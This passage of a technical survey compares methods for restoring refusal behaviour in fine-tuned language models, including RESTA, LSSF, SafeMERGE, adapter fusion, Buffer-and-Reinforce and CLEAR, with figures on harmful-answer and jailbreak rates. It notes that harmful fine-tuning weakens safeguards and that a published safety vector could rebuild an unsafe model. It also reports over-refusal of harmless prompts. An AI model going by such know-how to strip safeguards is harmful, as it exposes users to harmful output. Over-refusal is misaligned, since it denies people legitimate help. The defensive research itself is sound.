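RESTA has an optional step called DARE ("drop and rescale"), which *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced for merging models. DARE sets each entry of a fine-tuning change to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. At p = 0.3, an entry of 0.7 becomes 0 in 30% of cases and 1.0 in the rest, so its average is still 0.7. Each output of a layer adds up thousands of such entries, so the random errors largely cancel. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) extends this argument from a layer's output to the model's average loss.

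Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on performance. This worked when the changes were small, usually within 0.002, but failed for models that had gone through further pre-training, where changes reached about 0.03.

In RESTA, DARE randomly zeroes some entries of the task's update and rescales the rest, but leaves the safety vector unchanged. It isn't obvious why this should make a model safer, because if random dropping preserves the average effect of an update, it should preserve the harm along with the skill. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the zeroed entries give the safety vector more room to act, but they concede that the rescaling may cancel the benefit. With DARE alone, the average rate of harmful answers on their main test fell only from 33.57% to 31.50% for LoRA, and from 22.16% to 22.02% for full fine-tuning.

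### The original results

The 2024 experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and five training sets: three of Alpaca instructions (in Chinese, Hindi and English), a coding set, and the GSM8K arithmetic problems. GPT-4 judged the answers to four sets of harmful prompts. One of these, CATQA, has 550 questions in 11 categories. It also supplied the 100 questions used to make the safety vector, so the other three sets are more independent tests. All runs used a coefficient of 0.5 and a drop rate of 0.3.

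The table gives the average share of harmful answers across the five tasks. For full fine-tuning on the last two prompt sets, the paper's averages don't match its scores for the individual tasks, so the figures below are averages of those scores.

| Harmful prompts | Fine-tuning | Untuned model | No repair | RESTA | RESTA with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA | LoRA | 2.18% | 33.57% | 13.22% | 12.17% |
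| HarmfulQA | LoRA | 1.53% | 18.21% | 5.85% | 5.44% |
| AdversarialQA | LoRA | 1.51% | 29.74% | 10.28% | 8.58% |
| DangerousQA | LoRA | 1.51% | 7.83% | 2.46% | 1.41% |
| CATQA | full | 2.18% | 22.16% | 4.68% | 4.34% |
| HarmfulQA | full | 1.53% | 10.60% | 1.54% | 2.16% |
| AdversarialQA | full | 1.51% | 16.49% | 3.57% | 3.69% |
| DangerousQA | full | 1.51% | 5.69% | 0.75% | 1.19% |

With LoRA, RESTA removed between 61% and 69% of the harmful answers, but on three of the four sets the repaired models still gave several times as many as the untuned model. DARE helped a little on all four. With full fine-tuning, RESTA brought the models much closer to their original safety, and DARE made safety slightly worse on three sets. The fully tuned models had lost less safety during tuning, so a coefficient of 0.5 may have suited them better.

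The repairs had little effect on task performance. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the LoRA model trained on code solved 15.85% before RESTA and 14.63% after, a loss of two problems. The untuned model solved 11.59%. The arithmetic score stayed at 26.38% for LoRA and rose from 31.39% to 31.84% for full fine-tuning. The evaluation did not include a test of over-refusal.

The safety vector came from English questions and carried over only partly to other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CATQA, RESTA lowered the LoRA models' average from 53.59% to 27.39%, while the untuned model scored 10.20%. (The repaired scores for full fine-tuning on the Chinese translation are identical to these, digit for digit, so one set is probably a copying error.)

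Later tests have been less favourable. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), RESTA raised the safety score of eight public fine-tunes of the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale.

### LSSF: adding only part of the vector

Training a copy of a model to be harmful probably changes more than its refusals, and V includes those side effects. In *LSSF* (low-rank safety subspace fusion), Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) try to filter them out before adding V.

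They run 128 harmful prompts, paired with refusals, through the safe model and record the outputs of each weight matrix. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in which those outputs vary, and a singular value σᵢ for the strength of each. A direction's share pᵢ is its squared strength divided by the total:

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

To decide how many directions to keep, they calculate an entropy, which measures how widely the strength is spread:

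H_r = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_r log p_r)

They keep enough directions for H_r to exceed a chosen fraction η of the full sum. For example, if three directions have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first accounts for 31% of the entropy and the first two for 71%. A threshold of 0.5 therefore keeps two directions, and 0.9 keeps all three. A plain cut-off at half the squared strength would keep only the first, so the entropy rule tends to keep more of the weaker directions.

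The repair adds αUUᵀV to the fine-tuned weights, where the columns of U are the directions kept and α sets the strength. An optional weighting boosts the strongest directions most. Safe LoRA projects the task's update, whereas LSSF projects the correction, so LSSF can't delete task learning just because that learning lies outside the safety directions.

The same η keeps a different number of directions in each matrix, because a matrix needs fewer directions when its information about refusal is more concentrated. In Llama-3.1-8B, this information is most concentrated in the query matrices in the early layers and in the attention output matrices in the deeper layers. In layer 15, the share of directions kept in the query and value matrices differs by more than 30% at η = 0.9. If that means percentage points, at least one of the two keeps more than 30% of its directions, which isn't very low-rank.

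LSSF works only if these directions still control refusal after fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues claim that they remain stable, but the evidence is indirect. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA to resist adversarial prompts. Its refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 87% to 99%, but its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.29 to 31.42. When they added only the part of the change that the filter kept to the original model, the refusal rate again reached 99% and the reasoning score was 68.20. The filter evidently preserved the safety gain while removing most of the damage to reasoning.

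This shows that the filtered change works on the original model, but not that the directions stay the same while a model learns a new task. The repairs are better evidence for that, because directions found before fine-tuning restored refusals afterwards. The paper doesn't test this directly by computing the directions again after fine-tuning and measuring how far they had turned. Its mathematical argument doesn't establish this either, because it assumes that the part of V that harms general ability has no effect on safety. Researchers disagree about whether a single safety subspace exists, a question that comes up again with NeWTral.

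Even so, the repair results are strong. Zhou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics, with some harmful examples mixed in, and measured refusals with Llama Guard 3. Llama-3.1-8B refused 4% of AdvBench prompts before repair and all of them after LSSF, while its sorting accuracy went from 63% to 64%. With RESTA, it refused only 33% and its accuracy fell to 25%. RESTA did much better on Qwen2.5-7B, with 94% refusals and 63% accuracy, compared with 100% and 68% for LSSF.

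However, this version of RESTA added the whole safety vector, whereas the 2024 paper added half of it. This may explain some of the lost accuracy, and a fair comparison would have tried several scaling coefficients.

### SafeMERGE: repairing only the layers that fail a test

SafeMERGE, the 2025 method by Djuhera and colleagues, borrows its test from Safe LoRA and leaves alone every layer whose cosine reaches the threshold τ. It merges each of the others with the matching layer of a second adapter, which has learned refusals from safety examples:

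merged update = α × task update + (1 − α) × safety update

The best values of α were between 0.6 and 0.9, so a merged layer still comes mostly from the task adapter. In the earlier example, the task update was (0.5, −0.4), which fails the test at a threshold of 0.7. If the safety adapter's update were (0, 0.2), merging at α = 0.8 would give (0.4, −0.28). The layer would keep 80% of its task learning, while Safe LoRA would have deleted all of it. However, merging would recover less of the lost safety weight than RESTA does.

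Like Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE fails to detect an update that points exactly against V, although Djuhera and colleagues write that its test catches updates opposed to the safety direction.

The experiments covered four models and two main tasks, GSM8K (arithmetic) and PubMedQA (biomedical research questions). All the adapters had rank 8 and changed only the query and value matrices. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of DirectHarm prompts whose answers Llama Guard 3 flagged as harmful.

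| Model and task | Untuned | LoRA, no repair | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, arithmetic | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 24.9 / 7.5 | 26.2 / 10.2 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, biomedical | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 57.1 / 5.8 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 72.2 / 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 74.2 / 11.9 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | 74.4 / 11.3 | 78.8 / 23.5 | 75.7 / 10.3 | 78.3 / 16.7 | 79.0 / 9.1 |
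| Qwen-2-7B, arithmetic | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 60.7 / 18.8 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B, biomedical | 73.6 / 18.2 | 79.6 / 26.0 | 75.8 / 18.5 | 82.8 / 19.5 | 80.3 / 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, arithmetic | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 56.3 / 18.3 | 78.1 / 19.4 | 78.4 / 10.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, biomedical | 73.2 / 14.2 | 78.8 / 20.2 | 74.2 / 15.7 | 79.1 / 17.1 | 79.5 / 11.1 |

SafeMERGE was safer than Safe LoRA in all eight comparisons and more accurate in six. It merged 28 of 64 layers in Llama-2 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. Merging as few as eight layers removed much of the harm. A second classifier, ShieldGemma, gave nearly the same safety scores.

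RESTA did much worse in Djuhera and colleagues' tests than in the original 2024 paper. On Qwen-2.5, it kept only 1.7 of the 22.4 points of accuracy that the arithmetic adapter had added. Removing the adapter would have lost little more accuracy and left a safer model. But Djuhera and colleagues couldn't obtain the original harmful data, so they built their safety vectors from two other sets. They tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.5 and judged 0.5 the best. It's unclear how much of the gap comes from the different data and how much from RESTA itself.

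The SafeMERGE paper also chose its settings on the same prompts it used to report its results, as earlier papers had done. To check for overfitting, it chose the threshold for Llama-3.1 on a fifth of the data and tested that threshold on the rest, with consistent results. Three further telecommunications tasks provide a stronger check, because their thresholds came from the earlier experiments. SafeMERGE was again safer than RESTA and Safe LoRA for all four models on all three tasks, and it was also more accurate than either.

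When distance replaced cosine similarity as the test for choosing layers, Llama-3.1's arithmetic accuracy dropped to 42.1%, compared with 73.8% for the untuned model. This result is hard to believe, because Ao and colleagues had used distance in SPLoRA with almost no loss of utility, and merging a few extra layers with a refusal adapter shouldn't lower arithmetic accuracy this much. The cause may be a poor setting rather than the distance measure.

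In six of the eight rows above, the repaired model gave fewer harmful answers than the untuned one, so the safety adapter must have added new refusals or safer replies. It may also have made the model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). Scores for following instructions and general knowledge barely changed, but neither test measures this.

### What each repair needs

| Repair | Models or adapters needed | Data needed | Main settings |
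|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | an aligned and an unaligned model | none | threshold |
| RESTA | a safe model and an unsafe copy of it | about 100 harmful questions with answers | coefficient |
| LSSF | a safe model and an unsafe copy of it | 500 harmful examples and 128 prompts with refusals | entropy threshold, strength |
| SafeMERGE | an aligned and an unaligned model, and a safety adapter | 100 to 2,500 safety examples | threshold, merging weight |

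RESTA and LSSF use harmful examples only to make the safety vector, so a user who can download a suitable vector doesn't need them. LSSF still needs its 128 prompts with refusals to determine which directions of the vector to keep. The vector is sensitive, though, because anyone who has it and the safe weights can reconstruct the unsafe copy.

SafeMERGE avoids training a harmful model, but its safety adapter needs testing because more safety data doesn't always help. Qwen-2 gave harmful answers 6.8% of the time after training on 500 safety examples and 9.2% after 2,500, so Djuhera and colleagues trained several versions of the adapter and used the safest.

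### What one coefficient can control

RESTA's γ sets how much of the safety vector is added overall, and for some models adjusting it is enough to restore safety. When Bhardwaj and colleagues raised γ from 0 to 1 on a model tuned on Chinese instructions, safety rose to about the level of the untuned Llama-2 and task performance changed little.

But a good value for one adapter may be wrong for another. With the same vector and the same γ of 0.5, the LoRA model trained on code still gave harmful answers to 20.93% of CATQA questions, while the one trained on Hindi instructions gave them to 6.20%. A published coefficient also means little without its vector. If longer or harsher harmful training doubled V from (0, 0.8) to (0, 1.6), a γ of 0.5 would have the effect that 1.0 had before. Djuhera and colleagues made two unsafe copies of Llama-2, one from each of their two datasets, and these gave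 harmful answers to 38.3% and 94.0% of DirectHarm prompts, so vectors for the same model can differ a great deal.

A single γ also can't give more correction to a badly damaged layer than to a healthy one. SafeMERGE partly addresses this by merging only selected layers, but it uses the same α for all of them. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) criticise such fixed strengths and instead learn one coefficient for each selected layer of a reusable safety adapter. They start each coefficient at 1 and adjust it using a few safety examples from the target domain. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this lowered average attack success rates by 17.5 to 26.0 percentage points across four tasks, with less than a point of accuracy lost on any of them. For Llama-3-8B, the reductions were only 2.8 to 7.7 points.

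Even with separate coefficients, each layer's correction keeps its original direction. If V in some layer is (0.3, 0.8) and the first weight must stay unchanged for the task, any coefficient that restores the second weight will also move the first. Avoiding this requires changing the vector itself, as LSSF tries to do.

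## A safety adapter merged with the task adapter

RESTA gets its safety vector by training a harmful copy of the model and subtracting it. Another approach is to train a safety adapter directly on harmful prompts paired with refusals, then add it to the task adapter. SafeMERGE merges the two adapters only in layers that fail a test, which requires an aligned and an unaligned model. Simpler methods merge the adapters in every layer and don't need those two models.

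### Two weights that add up to one

In *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest version on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained the task adapter on 30 instructions in a format that casts the model as an unquestioning assistant. Qi and colleagues had already found that this format weakens refusals. The safety adapter was trained on 10 to 30 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Some refusals were flat rejections and others were softer, conversational replies. Without the softer ones, the combined model also refused normal prompts.

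They combined the adapters with a single setting λ:

combined update = (1 − λ) × task update + λ × safety update

GPT-4 then graded the answers to harmful instructions from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is again the share of answers that scored 5.

| Task weight | Safety weight λ | Average harmfulness score | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 3.16 | 44.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.12 | 44.0% |
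| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.97 | 40.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.64 | 32.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.14 | 2.0% |

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the model largely kept its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but it tended to refuse harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Gudipudi and colleagues consider 0.7 and 0.3 more balanced. However, a third of the answers still received the worst grade at that setting, so safety was far from restored. Any fixed λ also applies to harmless requests, which is one reason to use adapters whose strength varies by request.

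About three-quarters of the improvement came between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.4. The cause is unclear because raising λ strengthens the safety adapter and weakens the task adapter at the same time. Running the task adapter alone at a weight of 0.6 would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include that test. When the researchers kept the task weight at 1 and added more of the safety adapter, MMLU scores fell.

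Two other details make the figures less certain. GPT-4 marked some replies as harmful because they opened with the obedient phrase from the training format, even when a refusal followed, so the starting rate of 44.2% may be too high. The 50 prompts for testing over-refusal came from XSTest, a collection that also supplied training prompts for both adapters, and the paper doesn't say whether any of the test prompts were also used in training.

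### Adding the products or mixing the factors

The formula above adds the two updates, each of which is a product BA. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately gives a different result, although it keeps the adapter at its original size.

Suppose each matrix is a single number. The task adapter has B₁ = 2 and A₁ = 1, and the safety adapter has B₂ = −1 and A₂ = 3. Their updates are 2 and −3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, adding the products gives

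0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0

Mixing the factors first gives B = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8 and A = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, and their product is 1.44. The safety adapter should have cancelled the task adapter's change, but most of that change remains. The difference comes mainly from the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which pair one adapter's output directions with the other's input directions in combinations that neither adapter learned.

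The result of mixing factors also depends on how training happens to split the task update between B₁ and A₁. A task adapter with B₁ = 1 and A₁ = 2 makes the same update of 2, but mixing its factors with the safety adapter's gives 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48 instead of 1.44. Adding the products still gives 0.

PEFT, the Hugging Face library that many developers use for LoRA, supports both operations. It adds the products when a user keeps both adapters active or combines them with the "cat" option, which places the B matrices side by side and stacks the A matrices. The resulting sum is exact, and its rank setting is the sum of the two adapters' ranks. The "svd" option also adds the products, then compresses the result to a chosen rank. The "linear" option mixes the factors. In recent versions, it multiplies both factors of each adapter by the square root of that adapter's weight. This gives each adapter's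 own product the right weight but keeps the cross terms, so the example comes to 2.45.

Gudipudi and colleagues used concatenation, the "cat" method. Someone who copied their weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but chose "linear" would get a different model, and the published harmfulness rates wouldn't apply to it.

### What refusal training costs

Combining adapters correctly doesn't help much if the safety adapter itself damages the model, though the evidence on this is mostly encouraging. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three instruct models on about 4,000 adversarial prompts paired with safe responses, once with LoRA and once by changing every weight. Neither method used general-purpose data. The attack success rates below come from WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts. MT-Bench measures conversation, and MATH-500 measures mathematics.

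| Model | Refusal training | Attack success rate | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 40.05% | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.80% | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | full | 0.05% | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 18.30% | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | full | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
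| Mistral-7B | none | 56.70% | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 7.15% | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 |
| Mistral-7B | full | 0.00% | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 |

LoRA gave most of the safety benefit with little loss of capability, although Mistral lost 3.5 points on MMLU. Full fine-tuning almost eliminated harmful answers but badly damaged two of the models. Their MMLU scores of 9.34 and 6.25 are well below the 25% or so expected from guessing, so they probably reflect refusals more than lost knowledge. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that these models often refused harmless instructions.

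The LoRA models could also be repaired repeatedly. Mou and colleagues split the adversarial prompts into three groups and trained the models on them in three rounds, as a developer might after discovering new attacks. Llama's attack success rate fell from 18.30% to 10.80%, then 5.75%, then 1.50%, while its MT-Bench score fell from 7.43 to 7.16.

They explain the small loss in performance geometrically. For each weight matrix, they found the eight input directions on which the safety update acts most strongly and the eight on which the original matrix does. The largest cosine similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. An update that responds to different inputs from those that drive the model's main computations should interfere less with those computations. This would also explain why the LoRA updates disturbed the model's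 hidden states less on harmless prompts, even though they were larger than those from full fine-tuning in most layers.

However, a value below 0.1 means that the LoRA updates overlap with the model's main directions about as little as unrelated directions would. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096 = 0.016, and the largest value among thousands of such pairs would be roughly 0.06. The LoRA adapters that Mou and colleagues trained on finance and on code provide a more informative comparison. Both overlapped more with the original model than the safety adapter did, and both did more damage to general performance.

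None of these experiments included a task adapter. A safety update can avoid the original model's strongest directions and still interfere with what a medical or coding adapter has learned, so some combinations may fail even when each adapter works well alone.

### Refusal training on a reasoning model

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a harder test. Training them to reason often weakens their refusals, and restoring the refusals often weakens their reasoning. In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen to refuse unsafe requests. They tested safety on 310 harmful requests and reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and two sets of programming problems.

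Full fine-tuning made the models safe but lowered their reasoning scores. With LoRA, the best versions of the 7B model did slightly better than the original on every reasoning task, and their safety score was about 0.03 lower than after full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 14B model with LoRA was about as safe as after full fine-tuning and lost a little reasoning accuracy. These results come from the best of ten saved versions, one from each pass over the data, so an ordinary training run might do slightly worse.

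Xue and Mirzasoleiman then looked for the smallest adapter that would work on the 14B model and found that rank 1 was enough. Higher ranks generally lowered reasoning scores, and safety also fell between rank 4 and rank 64, perhaps because those adapters are harder to train.

The adapter's location also affected the results. Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward block, which expands the hidden state with an "up" and a "gate" matrix and then shrinks it with a "down" matrix. An adapter on the up matrices alone did about as well as one on the whole block, and better on programming. Adapting only the down matrices did noticeably worse. Adapting only layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 gave nearly the same results as adapting all of them, while adapting 16 earlier or 16 later layers did worse. The study covers one model family, so these findings may not apply to others.

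The overlap with the original weights was again smaller for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, but sometimes only slightly. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed more of the overlap after training, the results improved on some tasks and got worse on another. Low overlap may therefore be only part of the reason LoRA does so little damage.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained each safety adapter on the finished reasoning model, so the adapter could adjust to what the model had already learned. In the fusion experiment, Gudipudi and colleagues trained their two adapters separately and combined them afterwards. Separate training makes a safety adapter reusable, but it can't prevent conflicts with a particular task adapter.

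### Buffer-and-Reinforce: protecting the task adapter's directions

*Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) deals with these conflicts during and after the user's training. Its method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, is for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data without knowing whether it contains harmful examples.

The company prepares two adapters in advance. It attaches the first while the customer's adapter trains and removes it before deployment. This temporary adapter absorbs the changes that would otherwise weaken refusals, so the customer's adapter mainly learns the task. The company has to keep the temporary adapter secure because it could be misused. The second is a safety adapter trained on both refusals and helpful answers. When it was trained only on refusals, it made the model refuse everything.

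The merge tries to keep the safety adapter away from the customer's work. The customer's update B_U A_U can change a layer's output only in the directions given by the columns of B_U. A QR decomposition converts those columns into a matrix Q, whose columns cover the same directions but are perpendicular and have length 1. The company then computes

S′ = (I − αQQᵀ)S

final weights = original weights + ½(B_U A_U + S′)

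S is the safety update and I is the identity matrix. The setting α controls how much of the overlap to remove. At α = 1, S′ has no component in the customer's directions.

For example, suppose the customer's update is (1, 0) and the safety update is (−0.5, 0.8), which conflict in the first number. A plain average gives (0.25, 0.4). With α = 1, the safety update becomes (0, 0.8) and the average is (0.5, 0.4), which keeps more of the customer's update. Ham and colleagues chose α = 0.1, which gives (0.275, 0.4). This is close to the plain average because their merge removes only a little of the safety update that lies along the customer's directions.

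Each part of the method was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 customer examples, mostly arithmetic problems. The harmful score is the percentage of replies to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged. Each table cell gives the harmful score, then the arithmetic accuracy. The untuned model had a harmful score of 19.2 and an arithmetic accuracy of 62.8.

| Temporary adapter | Safety adapter | Merge | 10% harmful data | Harmless data |
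|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | none | 75.2 / 68.4 | 32.6 / 71.3 |
| yes | no | none | 18.0 / 75.4 | 17.8 / 75.1 |
| no | yes | plain average | 9.6 / 67.3 | 3.8 / 68.9 |
| no | yes | QR | 21.8 / 56.6 | 8.5 / 75.5 |
| yes | yes | plain average | 4.7 / 74.0 | 4.3 / 74.1 |
| yes | yes | QR | 8.4 / 77.5 | 8.9 / 76.4 |

The rows without a temporary adapter apply to someone who has downloaded a finished adapter. Plain averaging with the safety adapter reduced the harmful score from 75.2 to 9.6 and lowered accuracy by only about one point. QR merging did much worse on the contaminated data. Ham and colleagues explain that it treats everything in the customer's adapter as part of the task, so it also protects what the adapter learned from harmful examples. On harmless data, QR merging worked almost as well as the complete method. The better merge therefore depends on whether the training data was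 clean, which someone who downloads an adapter often can't know.

With the temporary adapter, QR merging raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.5 points over the plain average but roughly doubled the harmful score. On the contaminated data, α settings from 0.1 to 1.0 all gave harmful scores between 8.4 and 9.5 and accuracies between 75.8 and 77.5, with no clear trend. Oddly, removing a tenth of the overlap had about the same effect as removing all of it. Accuracy in the main experiments varied by about one point between runs, so there may be little reason to prefer 0.1 to 1.0.

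Ham and colleagues also compare their merge with Safe LoRA. They report a harmful score of 8.4 for the merge and 18.0 for Safe LoRA, with accuracies of 77.5 and 63.3. Safe LoRA usually projects the customer's update onto the difference between an instruct model and a pre-trained model, but they describe projecting it onto the safety adapter's directions. This projection removed more than 99.9% of the update along its original direction, which explains why the Safe LoRA scores are so close to the untuned model's 19.2 and 62.8.

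Their main experiments use the usual Safe LoRA, which scored 26.0 on harm and 72.8 on accuracy. Buffer-and-Reinforce is still better on both measures, though its lead in accuracy shrinks from 14.2 points to 4.7. But unlike Safe LoRA, it requires control of the customer's training.

The complete method also reduced the harmful score from 59.1 to 3.0 on Gemma-2-9B and from 72.2 to 5.5 on Qwen3-4B, with slightly higher accuracy on both. The repaired Llama was less robust against two automated methods that keep rewriting a prompt until the model complies, with harmful scores of 20.0 and 27.0. Preparing the two adapters took about 30 minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor, and each later merge took about 15 seconds.

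### SafeGene: one safety adapter for several tasks

SafeGene also reuses a safety adapter, but it doesn't need control of the user's training. Wang and colleagues start with a safe model and a copy whose refusals they have slightly weakened. They attach a LoRA adapter to every layer of the copy and train it to respond to harmful prompts as the safe model does. Harmless examples in the training data help preserve the copy's general ability.

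Some layers contribute little to safety or interfere with ordinary answers, so the next step is to choose which ones to keep. Wang and colleagues measure the average size of each layer's hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, and compute

score = max(0, size on harmful prompts − γ × size on harmless prompts)

where γ sets the penalty for responding to harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the 70% of layers with the highest scores gave better safety and accuracy than keeping them all. It was also safer than keeping 70% at random.

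The user then adds this smaller safety adapter to a finished task adapter, which stays at full strength. Only the layer coefficients are trained, on harmless examples and the few safety examples. One penalty pulls each coefficient towards 1 and another pulls it towards zero, so a layer that doesn't help can end up contributing nothing.

This recalibration made only a small difference in the published tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate on BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts, was 49.6% after task training. The safety adapter with every coefficient fixed at 1 lowered it to 36.0%, and recalibration lowered it to 34.6%. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Someone without suitable safety examples could skip this step and keep about nine-tenths of the reduction in attack success, at least on tasks like these.

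SafeGene also did better than the older methods on the same model. Its attack success rate, averaged over two sets of harmful prompts, was 33.8%, compared with 36.8% for SaLoRA, 37.8% for SafeMERGE and 40.6% for Safe LoRA. Task accuracy was almost identical. Wang and colleagues ran the older methods with their default settings, so tuning them might narrow the gap.

The repaired model's rate of 33.8% is slightly below the untuned model's 35.4%, and both may be high largely because of the judge. A second judge assessed a sample of 2,400 replies and counted only 80 successful attacks after task training and 11 after SafeGene. Both judges found a clear improvement, but the second judge's rate before the repair was about 3%, while the first judge's average on the same three prompt sets was 43%.

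The safety adapter fits only models with the same architecture, so Wang and colleagues made one for each of the five models they tested. They reused each on four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. All four have short answers from a fixed list. A task adapter for writing code or giving medical advice changes much more of what a model writes, so it would better test whether the coefficients can stay at 1.

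## Safety adapters applied request by request

A safety adapter merged into a model changes its answers to a harmful question and a cookery question alike, which helps to explain the over-refusal that Gudipudi and colleagues saw with fixed weights. A gate avoids this by scoring each request and setting the adapter's strength to match:

output = (W + gΔW)h

Here h is the layer's input, ΔW is the safety adapter's update, and g is the gate's score, which lies between 0 and 1. The layer behaves as it did before the repair when g is 0, and the adapter acts at full strength when g is 1.

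Suppose that, for both a harmless prompt and a harmful one, a layer's original output is 2.0 and the safety adapter contributes −1.0. A merged adapter gives 1.0 for both. A gate multiplies the adapter's contribution by a score for each prompt. If the harmless prompt scores 0.05 and the harmful one 0.9, the outputs are 1.95 and 1.1, so the harmful prompt gets most of the correction and the harmless one very little. Even a score of 0.05 can change an answer, because small differences accumulate over dozens of layers.

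### CLEAR: one score for each prompt

*CLEAR* (2026) applies this formula to a rank-8 safety adapter on the query and value matrices. The model first processes the prompt with the adapter switched off. The gate, a two-layer neural network, then computes g from hidden states in three middle and late layers. The model processes the prompt again with the adapter at strength g, which stays fixed for the whole reply.

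The gate and the adapter train together on about 262,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, roughly half of them harmful. The gate learns from all the prompts, while the adapter learns only from the harmful ones, paired with safe replies. The training objective also pushes the two groups of scores apart. For a harmful prompt with score g_u and a harmless one with score g_s, the penalty is

max(0, m − (g_u − g_s))

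With a margin m of 0.7, scores of 0.9 and 0.05 get no penalty, while scores of 0.6 and 0.3 get a penalty of 0.4. The penalty seems to help. When the researchers trained a gate for Gemma-2-2B on plain classification alone, the attack success rate was 3.25% instead of zero, and the model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts instead of 9.6%.

The main experiments compare CLEAR with an ordinary safety adapter that is always on. They measure attack success rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and over-refusal rates on the harmless prompts in XSTest.

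| Model | Safety training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none added | 32.25% | 2.8% | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | adapter always on | 0.00% | 6.4% | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | CLEAR | 0.50% | 4.8% | 73.46 | 63.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | none added | 9.50% | 4.8% | 46.47 | 56.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | adapter always on | 1.00% | 4.4% | 38.21 | 54.52 |
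| Gemma-2-2B | CLEAR | 0.00% | 9.6% | 41.62 | 55.40 |

On Llama, CLEAR and the always-on adapter both stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but CLEAR lost 1.6 points of arithmetic accuracy while the always-on adapter lost 8.3. On MMLU, CLEAR did slightly worse than the always-on adapter. CLEAR's gate must have opened at least partly for some of these exam questions, because otherwise CLEAR's score would have matched the original model's.

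On Gemma, CLEAR refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as the always-on adapter did, which is surprising because a gate can only weaken an adapter. The cause is probably a difference in what the adapters learned, since CLEAR's was trained only on harmful prompts and the always-on one was apparently trained on harmless prompts too. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. Running CLEAR's own adapter with g fixed at 1 would isolate it, but the paper doesn't report that test.

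Real gate scores can also be much closer together than 0.05 and 0.9. On Qwen2.5 models, the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts was 0.24 at 7 billion parameters and only 0.09 at 0.5 billion. In the 7-billion model, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 96% of the time (an AUC of 0.96), compared with 78% in the smallest model. CLEAR still lowered the attack success rate to 2% or less at all four sizes, and arithmetic accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. Unless the smallest model's scores were all very low, its harmless prompts received nearly as much of the adapter as its harmful ones. The adapter itself may have done little damage in that model.

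Most of these tests used instruct models, and none used a model with a task adapter. A task adapter changes the hidden states that the gate uses as input, so anyone who adds CLEAR to a model with a task adapter should at least retest the gate and may have to retrain it.

### Apple's modules that read the model without changing it

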